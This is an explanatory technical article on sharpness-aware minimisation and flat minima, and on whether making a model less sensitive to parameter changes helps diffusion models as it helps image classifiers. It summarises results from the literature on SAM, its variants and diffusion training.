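# Sharpness-aware minimisation and gradient-norm regularisation, and whether they work for diffusion models

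## Sharpness, generalisation and the training of diffusion models

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures its error. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and gradient-norm regularisation steer training towards parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Researchers developed the two methods mostly on image classifiers, where they often improve accuracy on images outside the training set. A diffusion model instead generates images by removing noise step by step. Its loss measures how well it predicts that noise, but its users care about the images it produces. This raises the question of whether making a diffusion model less sensitive to parameter changes helps it as it helps classifiers. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) considered much the same question in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* and found the connection far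 less intuitive than it is for classifiers.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

Suppose a training set holds $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a network with parameters $\theta$ has loss $\ell(\theta; x_i)$ on each of them. The training loss is the average

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i).$$

The population loss is the same average over the whole distribution that the examples came from. Practitioners can't compute it exactly, so they estimate it on a held-out test set. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss (for classifiers, people often quote the difference in accuracy instead). Large networks can fit their training data at many parameter settings, and Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from the observation that settings with similar training loss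 can have very different population loss. The training loss alone is therefore not enough to find a setting with low population loss.

One candidate is the shape of the loss around the setting. The gradient $g$ is the vector of first derivatives of $L$ with respect to the parameters, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

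At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the Hessian alone determines how fast the loss rises nearby. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly around it and flat if the loss rises slowly.

A network with a single parameter shows why flat minima might generalise better. Suppose it has two minima with zero training loss, one with curvature 1 and one with curvature 100, so that the loss at distance $d$ is $d^2/2$ near the first and $50d^2$ near the second. If the population loss has the same two valleys, each shifted by 0.1 because the training set is only a sample, then the population loss is 0.005 at the flat solution and 0.5 at the sharp one. *Low-Pass Filtering SGD for Recovering Flat Optima* (Bisla, Wang and Choromanska, 2022) illustrates the idea with a similar drawing. The argument assumes that both valleys keep their shape and shift by about the same distance, and researchers dispute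 how well that describes real networks.

### Four measures of sharpness

With more than one parameter, "how fast the loss rises" depends on the direction, and different measures treat the directions differently.

| Measure | Definition | Near a minimum, for small perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss increase | $\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$ |
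| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ | curvature in the steepest direction |
| Hessian trace | $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of the eigenvalues | total curvature over all directions |
| Low-pass-filter (LPF) measure | average of $L(\theta+\tau)$ over Gaussian noise $\tau$ with variance $\sigma^2$ per parameter | $L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ |

The right-hand column sorts the four into two pairs. The worst-case increase depends on the largest curvature in any direction, while the LPF measure depends on the sum of the curvatures over all directions. These can differ a lot. For example, if a model with a million parameters has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.001 in every other, the largest eigenvalue is 100 and the trace is about 1,100. Flattening that one direction would nearly eliminate the worst-case increase but reduce the trace by less than a tenth.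 Away from a minimum, the worst-case increase for a small radius $\rho$ is roughly $\rho$ times the gradient's length.

The LPF measure includes the loss at the centre, so a model can get a lower value just by fitting its training data better, even if the shape of the loss around it is unchanged. To control for this, Bisla and colleagues trained their classifiers to the same training loss, about 0.01. They trained 2,916 ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, varying batch size, learning rate, width and four other settings. They then compared each measure's ranking of the networks with the ranking by generalisation gap. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the LPF measure reached 0.61, the trace 0.54 and the largest eigenvalue 0.42. But among networks that differed only in width, the LPF correlation was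 −0.76, because the wider networks were sharper and generalised better. At least some of the overall relation therefore depends on which settings the experimenter varies.

### Sensitivity to parameters and sensitivity to inputs

All four measures hold the data fixed and move the parameters. One can also hold the parameters fixed and measure how much the output changes when the image changes slightly. Novak, Bahri and colleagues did this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's output probabilities with respect to its input pixels. If Gaussian noise of small variance $v$ is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the output is about $v$ times the sum of the squared entries of that matrix. Across thousands of fully connected classifiers, networks with smaller Jacobians tended to generalise better,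 and training on random labels made the Jacobian larger. The researchers cautioned against extending the result to tasks where the right answer can change when the input changes slightly.

A related quantity, input loss curvature, is the size of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the data point. It is easy to confuse with the Hessian above, which contains the second derivatives with respect to the parameters.

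The two kinds of sensitivity do have a mathematical link, which *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) traces to the first layer. That layer multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$, so the network's output $f$ depends on the two only through the product $W_1x$. Write $u$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to that product. The derivative with respect to the weights is then $u x^\top$, with size $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, and the derivative with respect to the input is $W_1^\top u$. Combining them gives

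$$\lVert \nabla_x f \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert W_1\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\;\lVert \nabla_{W_1} f\rVert.$$

When a network with squared loss fits every training example exactly, the Hessian trace is proportional to the average squared derivative of the network's output $f$ with respect to the parameters. Flatness in the parameters then bounds input sensitivity at the training points. The bound includes a factor that grows with the first-layer weights, so a network with large first-layer weights can have a small trace and still react strongly to its input. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) notes that the bound alone does not explain the strong correlation found in experiments between sensitivity to the parameters and sensitivity to the input.

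### From flat minima to large-batch training

Interest in flat minima predates deep learning's success. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed an algorithm that searches for large connected regions of parameter space where the error stays roughly constant. They drew on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down. In a wide flat region, each weight can be specified with only a few digits because small changes to it barely affect the error. The network therefore has a short description and should overfit less. The longer journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), reports that the method outperformed ordinary training and weight decay in an application to stock market prediction.

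The idea came back because of a practical problem with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples at each step. Larger batches make it easier to spread the work over many processors, but they also seemed to produce worse models. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was high with both batch sizes. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, by 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 5.3 points for a deep network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes.

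They then searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss they could find, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, the rise was about 9% after small-batch training and 925% after large-batch training. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose sharply only within a subspace of perhaps 5% of the dimensions. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of sharp minima, and that large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so.

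This is suggestive, but batch size also changes other things, including how many updates a network gets in one pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) aimed to close the generalisation gap between large and small batches, and the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes work that did so by adapting the number of updates. Researchers also trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, with batches of 8,192 and no loss of accuracy by rescaling the learning rate and warming it up gradually. So large batches need not generalise badly. Sharpness was still correlated with test accuracy, though the cause was unsettled, and SAM built on this correlation by training networks to lower the highest loss within a small ball around their current parameters.

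### How a diffusion model trains and samples

The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ between 1 and $T$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with variance 1 in every pixel, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ levels, and under their schedule the last one keeps the image at well under 1% of its original strength. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts the noise. Its denoising loss is the average squared error over images, noise levels and noise draws:

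$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2.$$

A network could equally predict the clean image. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that the two errors are fixed multiples of each other at any one noise level. Reducing one therefore reduces the other, but the multiple changes with $t$, so the choice of target affects how much each noise level counts in training.

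Predicting noise amounts to estimating the score, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data with respect to the data point. The score points towards more probable images. Given the clean image $x_0$, the density of $x_t$ is Gaussian and its score is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of $\epsilon$ over all of them, which equals $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the true score.

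Sampling runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, for $t = T, \dots, 1$,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ (with $\bar\alpha_0 = 1$), $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the image and adds some new noise back, except at the final step. With 1,000 levels that makes 1,000 runs of the network per image, though practitioners often skip levels to save time. In training, the input is always a real image with real noise on it. In sampling, it is the product of the network's own earlier predictions, and their errors can build up. Researchers call this exposure bias, and it gives input sensitivity a practical importance here that it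 lacks in a classifier that runs once.

The usual yardstick for the results is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained classifier called Inception converts every generated image and every reference image into a vector of features. With means $\mu_g, \mu_r$ and covariances $\Sigma_g, \Sigma_r$ for the generated and reference sets,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right).$$

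Lower is better for both FID and bits per dimension, which measures likelihood, but the two can rank models differently. Ho and colleagues compared the loss above with a weighted version that bounds the likelihood of the data. The weighted version gave a slightly better bound on test images, 3.70 against 3.75 bits per dimension, but much worse samples, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17.

Most diffusion models do not sample with the parameters that training ends on. They use an exponential moving average (EMA), which after every update moves a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the current parameters:

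$$\theta_{\mathrm{EMA}} \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{EMA}} + \lambda\,\theta.$$

Ho and colleagues set $1-\lambda$ to 0.9999, so the average covers roughly the last 10,000 updates. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), a close relative, takes an equal-weight average of checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals late in training. The paper that introduced it, *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), reports that SWA finds much broader optima than ordinary training. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) instead suggests that averaging removes noise from the training path and so may act as a substitute for lowering the learning rate.

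For diffusion models, the mundane account looks better so far. On CIFAR-10 with 100 sampling steps, Lee and colleagues found that EMA cut a baseline model's FID from 8.80 to 4.06, while its LPF value went from 0.097 to 0.099. Sample quality improved greatly without any improvement in flatness by that measure. A fair trial of SAM on a diffusion model should therefore use EMA in both arms, since EMA adds little overhead and practitioners already use it.

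### Two meanings of generalisation

A classifier generalises if it does well on held-out data. A diffusion model can generalise in that sense too, if its denoising loss is about as low on unseen images as on training images. Ho and colleagues reported a gap of at most 0.03 bits per dimension between their likelihood bounds on training and test data, and took this as a sign that the model was not overfitting.

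In the other sense, a model generalises if it produces new images from the same distribution as its training examples rather than copies of them. Copying individual training examples is called memorisation. Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, prove that a model that exactly minimised the denoising loss on a finite training set would return the training images. They also cite a published example of a score estimate with small error whose samples are just blurred training images, so generalising in the first sense does not guarantee generalising in the second.

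FID doesn't close that gap, because the reference images are by convention the training set, and a model that only reproduced those images would score close to zero. The model of Ho and colleagues had an FID of 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. They looked for copies separately, by comparing generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training data.

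## How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret and colleagues derived SAM's objective, the highest loss in a small ball around the current parameters, from a bound on the population loss. They then simplified it so that each update needs only two gradients. These simplifications save compute, and when researchers have undone them, accuracy has usually stayed the same or fallen slightly.

### The bound and its limits

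Write $L_{\mathrm{pop}}$ for the population loss, $k$ for the number of parameters and $\rho$ for the perturbation radius, which is the size of the ball. Foret and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-q$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples,

$$L_{\mathrm{pop}}(\theta) \le \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{k\log\!\left(1+\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log n}{k}}\Big)^2\right)+4\log\frac{n}{q}+\tilde O(1)}{n-1}}.$$

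The maximum is the highest training loss in the ball. The square root is a complexity penalty, which grows with the number of parameters and with their length relative to the radius, and shrinks as the training set grows. (The $\tilde O(1)$ covers some slowly growing terms.)

The proof starts from a PAC-Bayesian bound, a standard tool for limiting the average population loss of networks drawn at random from some distribution. Here the distribution is Gaussian noise around $\theta$, and the bound is the average training loss under the same noise plus a penalty. Nearly all of the noise falls inside the ball, so the average training loss can't be much above the maximum over the ball. To get from the noisy networks back to $\theta$ itself, the proof assumes that adding the noise doesn't lower the population loss. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold for a finished network, but not for every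 parameter setting.

The guarantee is weak in practice. For a network with 10 million parameters, 50,000 training images and a radius of 0.05, the square root exceeds 1 once the parameter vector is longer than about 0.004. Real networks of that size have far longer parameter vectors, so the upper bound on their error rate is above 1, which is uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1.

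Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that the bound is derived for random perturbations, and that replacing these with the worst case only loosens it. Taking a separate worst case for each batch, as SAM does in practice, loosens it further. If the bound explained SAM's success, random perturbations should work best and per-batch worst-case perturbations worst. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, only the per-batch version substantially improved test error. So the bound is better read as the motivation for SAM than as an explanation of why it works.

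### From the objective to an algorithm

The exact form of the square root depends on details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replaced it with ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameters with an adjustable strength $\gamma$:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta) + \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation $\delta$ that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to lower that loss.

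Solving the inner problem exactly would take a search at every update. For a small radius, though, the loss is nearly linear across the ball, $L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top\delta$. Among all perturbations of length at most $\rho$, the product $g^\top\delta$ is largest for the one that points along the gradient:

$$\hat\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The approximate worst-case loss is then $L(\theta)+\rho\lVert g\rVert$, which is why SAM is closely related to a penalty on the gradient norm.

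The outer problem needs the derivative of $L(\theta+\hat\delta)$ with respect to $\theta$. Since $\hat\delta$ depends on $\theta$ too, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta+\hat\delta(\theta))\big] = \nabla L(\theta+\hat\delta) + \left(\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla L(\theta+\hat\delta).$$

The term with $\partial\hat\delta/\partial\theta$ involves the Hessian, because the Hessian determines how the gradient direction changes as the parameters move. Software can compute this term without storing the full Hessian, but doing so takes extra computation. Foret and colleagues dropped the term and kept only the gradient at the shifted point.

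They also tested how the extra term affects accuracy by training a WideResNet (a wide convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 with and without it. The update directions were almost the same for the first half of training but diverged near convergence, and the network trained with the extra term ended with the higher test error. Foret and colleagues had no explanation for this result, which comes from one network on one dataset.

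The resulting algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch and compute its gradient $g$ at the current parameters $\theta$.
2. Move temporarily to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient $g'$ of the same batch at that point.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and update it with $g'$, for example $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta g'$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Any optimiser can carry out the last step, including Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. The radius $\rho$ is the only new setting.

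### One step by hand

Take the loss $L(x,y)=\tfrac12(10x^2+y^2)$, a bowl with curvature 10 along $x$ and 1 along $y$. At the point $(1,1)$ the gradient is $(10,1)$ and its length is about 10.05. With $\rho=0.05$, the perturbation is

$$\hat\delta = 0.05\times\frac{(10,\,1)}{10.05}\approx(0.0498,\;0.0050).$$

The gradient at the shifted point $(1.0498, 1.0050)$ is about $(10.50, 1.005)$, so SAM enlarges the steep component of the gradient by 5% and the shallow one by 0.5%. With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent moves to $(0.900, 0.990)$, while SAM moves to about $(0.895, 0.990)$.

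For any quadratic loss, SAM multiplies the gradient's component along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by

$$1+\frac{\rho\lambda_i}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

The correction is proportional to curvature, so SAM changes the gradient most in steep directions. Relative to the gradient, the correction is mild early on and strong close to a minimum, because the gradient shrinks while the perturbation's length stays fixed. At $(0.01, 0.01)$ in the same bowl, SAM makes the steep component about 6 times larger and the shallow one 1.5 times larger.

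SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that this gradient points more accurately towards the highest nearby loss than the ordinary gradient does. In the bowl, the ordinary gradient at $(1,1)$ makes an angle of 5.71 degrees with the $x$ axis. The highest loss on the circle of radius 0.05 around that point lies at 5.47 degrees, and SAM's gradient also points at 5.47 degrees, so SAM steps almost directly away from the worst point. Chen and Zhou prove that if the loss is locally quadratic with positive curvature in every direction, moving a large enough distance along SAM's gradient leads to a higher loss than moving the same distance along the ordinary one. In plots from real training runs, SAM's gradient was still the more accurate of the two, but it often matched the direction of the highest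 nearby loss only roughly.

### The original experiments

In their CIFAR comparisons, Foret and colleagues ran every configuration five times. Because a SAM update requires two gradient computations, they also trained the baselines without SAM for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and reported the better of the standard and doubled runs. They chose SAM's radius from six values, using a tenth of the training set as validation data. The table shows some of their test error rates.

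| Task and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10, basic augmentation | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet, basic augmentation | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with heavy regularisation and augmentation | 10.6% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 epochs | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, best run | 20.3% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning a large pretrained EfficientNet | 11.8% | 11.4% |

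SAM helped most where little else was preventing overfitting. With strong augmentation and regularisation already in place, the PyramidNet gained only 0.3 points.

In the ImageNet rows, the best ResNet-152 with SAM trained for 400 epochs and the best one without it for 200. The extra training hardly matters there, since SAM had already reached an error of 18.5% at 200 epochs. For the smaller ResNet-50, 100 epochs of SAM gave 22.5%, while 200 epochs of ordinary training, which took about the same compute, gave 22.3%. SAM did better only with longer training, reaching 21.4% at 200 epochs, while ordinary training was still at 22.3% after 400. A practical advantage of SAM was that these networks could keep training without starting to overfit.

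SAM improved accuracy most when training labels were corrupted. Foret and colleagues randomly changed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels and tested on clean ones. Ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy and SAM reached 77.9%, close to the 81.0% of the best method designed for noisy labels. However, the result was very sensitive to the radius. In a variant that retrained the network on its own predicted labels, validation error at this noise level was 21% with a radius of 0.05, but 73% with 0.02 and 56% with 0.1.

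Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, later ran the same kind of test on the same type of network and found a much smaller gain, from 44.4% without SAM to 48.0% with it. They chose a radius of 0.01 from a grid that included 0.05. Their training recipe differed in other ways too, as the much better baseline suggests. At 40% noise they still found a clear gain, from 84.2% to 89.8%. SAM seems to help with noisy labels, for reasons that researchers still debate, but the 52-point jump is probably not typical.

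Foret and colleagues also checked that SAM finds flatter solutions. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 with ordinary training and 1.0 with SAM. SAM's solution was much flatter by this measure, though that alone does not show that flatness caused the better accuracy.

The basic CIFAR result has held up. Xie and colleagues again gave ordinary training twice as many epochs as SAM. Averaged over five networks, SAM still raised accuracy from 77.9% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.5% to 95.8% on CIFAR-10. For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, the error rate was 18.4% with ordinary training and 16.6% with SAM, very close to the original figures. Their language results are less convincing. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT on GLUE, a collection of nine text tasks, SAM raised the average score from 74.6 to 76.6, but about four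 fifths of the gain came from one very small dataset.

### Why small groups of examples work better

The bound and the objective both use the loss over the whole training set. The algorithm instead finds a worst-case perturbation for each batch. When several processors share a batch, each usually computes its own perturbation from its own part of the data, which avoids some communication between them. This changes the objective. If $S_1, S_2, \dots$ are groups of $m$ examples and $L_{S_j}$ is the average loss on group $j$, then training lowers the average over groups of

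$$\max_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert\le\rho} L_{S_j}(\theta+\delta_j),$$

with a separate $\delta_j$ for each group. The matching measure of sharpness is m-sharpness. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give lower test error, and that m-sharpness predicted the generalisation gap better as $m$ fell.

The group size matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the version that the theory describes, which computes the perturbation from the whole training set, and it barely improved on ordinary training. Computing it from groups of 128 examples produced the usual gains. They tested two explanations for why small groups help. The first was that a single gradient step finds the worst point more accurately when the group is small. This is true, but taking ten steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error. The second was that small groups change the behaviour of batch normalisation,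 a layer that rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch. But small groups still clearly helped in networks without these layers.

A more successful explanation came from Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*. It is easiest to follow for a simplified SAM that perturbs by $\rho g$ instead of $\rho g/\lVert g\rVert$. For a group with loss $L_S$, gradient $g_S$ and Hessian $H_S$, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately

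$$g_S+\rho H_S g_S = \nabla\!\left(L_S+\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert g_S\rVert^2\right).$$

So each group adds a penalty on its own squared gradient. A group's gradient is the full gradient plus sampling noise, and the noise has variance $\mathrm{Tr}(V)/m$, where $V$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Averaged over groups, training therefore lowers

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert g\rVert^2+\frac{\rho}{2m}\mathrm{Tr}(V).$$

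The last term penalises disagreement between examples, and its weight grows as the groups shrink. Shrinking the groups from 128 examples to 4 makes it 32 times stronger. If the whole training set determines the perturbation, the term vanishes.

Suppose a dataset has two examples, with gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ for some parameter. The full gradient for that parameter is zero, so full-dataset SAM doesn't perturb it and applies no penalty. With a separate perturbation for each example, SAM still penalises both gradients. This difference matters most late in training, when the full gradient is close to zero. For the log-likelihood losses that classifiers use, $V$ is then approximately equal to the Hessian, so penalising its trace is much like penalising the Hessian trace. Standard SAM normalises its step and has no such simple formula, but Luo and colleagues show that it follows a similar pattern.

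Other experiments fit this account. *SAMPa* reports that SAM can do worse than ordinary training if its two gradients come from different batches. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2024) splits the perturbation into the full gradient and the noise specific to the batch. Using the noise from another batch made generalisation worse, while perturbing along the noise alone did notably better than standard SAM. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the batch-specific part of the perturbation, which the original theory leaves out.

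Computing a separate perturbation for each small group of examples can improve accuracy substantially. *Improved Deep Neural Network Generalization Using m-Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Behdin, Song and colleagues, 2022) splits each batch of 512 into 32 groups of 16. (Confusingly, its $m$ is the number of groups rather than the group size.) On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-50 reached 80.7% accuracy with ordinary training, 81.5% with one perturbation per batch and 83.4% with 32. For a WideResNet, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 92 with ordinary training, 30 with one perturbation and 17 with 32. Using more than 32 groups helped little or made results worse, perhaps because a very small group gives a poor estimate of the perturbation direction. On large networks, using 32 perturbations took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as standard SAM, since small groups use a processor less efficiently.

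### Choosing the radius and the shape of the neighbourhood

A radius of 0.05 is a sensible starting point. Foret and colleagues used it for all their ImageNet runs, and it kept most of the gain on their other image tasks. Their best values for CIFAR-100 were mostly 0.1 or 0.2. Xie and colleagues used 0.05 for most tasks when they fine-tuned BERT, but as low as 0.005 for some. The radius measures how far the whole parameter vector moves, so in a model with 10 million parameters, a radius of 0.05 typically changes each parameter by only 0.000016.

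A fixed radius also has an awkward dependence on the scale of the parameters. In many networks one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing the output at all. The loss then rises at a different rate around the new parameters, so SAM would treat two identical functions differently. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) deals with this by measuring each parameter's change relative to its size. If $T$ is a diagonal matrix of the parameters' absolute values, ASAM requires $\lVert T^{-1}\delta\rVert\le\rho$, and the first-order solution becomes

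$$\hat\delta=\rho\,\frac{T^2g}{\lVert Tg\rVert}.$$

Large parameters may now move further than small ones, and rescaling the two layers rescales the perturbation to match. Fisher SAM instead measures the size of a perturbation by how much it changes the network's output.

It is unclear how much this improves accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, ASAM reached 94.8% accuracy and SAM 94.3%, but SAM's standard deviation between runs was 0.7 points. Ordinary training for twice as many epochs reached 94.2%, so this test can hardly distinguish the three methods.

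*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) treats each layer's weights as a matrix and measures the perturbation to them by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A perturbation with spectral norm $\rho$ changes the layer's output by at most $\rho$ times the length of its input. The steepest such perturbation is $\rho\,UV^\top$, where $G=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the layer's gradient. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strengths of the gradient's separate directions, and the perturbation sets all the nonzero strengths to $\rho$. For a gradient matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal, standard SAM would perturb the two entries by about $0.995\rho$ and $0.0995\rho$, while the spectral version perturbs both by $\rho$.

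Muon, an optimiser that many developers of large language models now use, applies the same equalisation to the update itself. Zhong and colleagues tested different combinations of neighbourhood and optimiser on ImageNet, training a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and a ResNet-50. The table gives the networks' validation accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

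| Neighbourhood | Transformer, AdamW | Transformer, Muon | ResNet-50, SGD | ResNet-50, Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no SAM) | 74.3 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Euclidean (standard SAM) | 79.2 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Spectral | 78.7 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

Standard SAM added about five points to the transformer with either optimiser, and well under one point to the ResNet. The spectral neighbourhood beat the standard one with Muon but was slightly worse with AdamW or SGD. No neighbourhood shape was best in every case, and the choice of optimiser mattered about as much as the shape. Why the optimiser and the shape interact is an open question.

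These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because every method trained for the same number of epochs and the SAM runs therefore computed twice as many gradients. Still, the transformer without SAM already reached 92% accuracy on its training images and 74% on validation images, so more epochs might not have helped it much. SAM lowered its training accuracy by about one percentage point and raised its validation accuracy by five.

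### How accurately to find the worst point

Finding the worst nearby point more accurately mostly doesn't improve SAM, although it should if SAM works by lowering the loss there. Foret and colleagues compared one and five gradient steps for this search, with 20 runs each. Test error on CIFAR-10 was 2.77% in both cases, and on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 16.72% to 16.60%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that extra steps on CIFAR-10 mainly shifted the best radius from 0.1 to 0.05. A more accurate search finds higher losses at the same distance, so a radius that worked for the less accurate search becomes too large.

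*1st-Order Magic* (Tiwary and Aananth, 2024) also compared the sharpness of the solutions, using the same single-step measure for all. The network trained with one inner step had a sharpness of 0.0048, while those trained with two, three or five steps had values between 0.0081 and 0.0096. Their accuracies were practically identical. With spreads of about 0.003, the difference in sharpness is only suggestive, but there is no sign that a better search gave flatter solutions.

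Chen and Zhou's geometric explanation is that the search path may curve well away from its starting direction after several steps. The gradient at the end of the path describes the slope there, so it may point towards a fairly flat region when applied back at the starting point. In their tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 80.9% with one step and 80.7% with four, a difference within the noise.

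Their alternative, XSAM, searches for the worst direction explicitly. It takes the plane that contains the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed point, evaluates the loss in 20 to 40 directions within that plane, and moves the parameters directly away from the one with the highest loss. That direction changes slowly relative to the two vectors during training, so one search per epoch is enough. The searches added between 0.2% and 5% to SAM's training time. On the same ResNet-18, XSAM reached 81.3% with one inner step and 81.4% with four, so extra steps did not reduce accuracy here. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it raised SAM's accuracy from 77.04% to 77.22%. XSAM consistently improved on SAM across the networks they tried, but the gains were small compared with SAM's gain over ordinary training, which for the ResNet-18 was from 78.6% to 80.9%. Even that comparison may overstate SAM's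 advantage, since Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate and weight decay for SAM and reused them for the other methods where they could.

### Reducing the cost

Computing the second gradient roughly doubles training time. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2023) report in *Randomized Sharpness-Aware Training for Boosting Computational Efficiency in Deep Learning* that ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 15.8 minutes, and SAM added another 16.0 minutes.

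One way to speed up SAM is to choose the perturbation without computing a new gradient. A random direction does this but gives up much of the benefit. It reached 82.3% accuracy in Tiwary and Aananth's test on CIFAR-100, where Foret and colleagues had reported 81.2% for ordinary training and 83.5% for SAM. Xie and colleagues found that reusing the gradient from the previous step's perturbed point did worse than ordinary training.

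Other substitutes have worked better. Momentum-SAM, one of the variants surveyed in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026), perturbs along the running average of past gradients that most optimisers already keep. *EMASAM* (2026) perturbs away from the exponential moving average of the parameters. It uses one backpropagation per update and reports the best test accuracy among the methods it compares. Diffusion training normally keeps a moving average of the parameters already, so computing this direction would add almost no work. *ZO-SAM* (2026) replaces one of the two backpropagations with an estimate from loss values, which need only forward passes.

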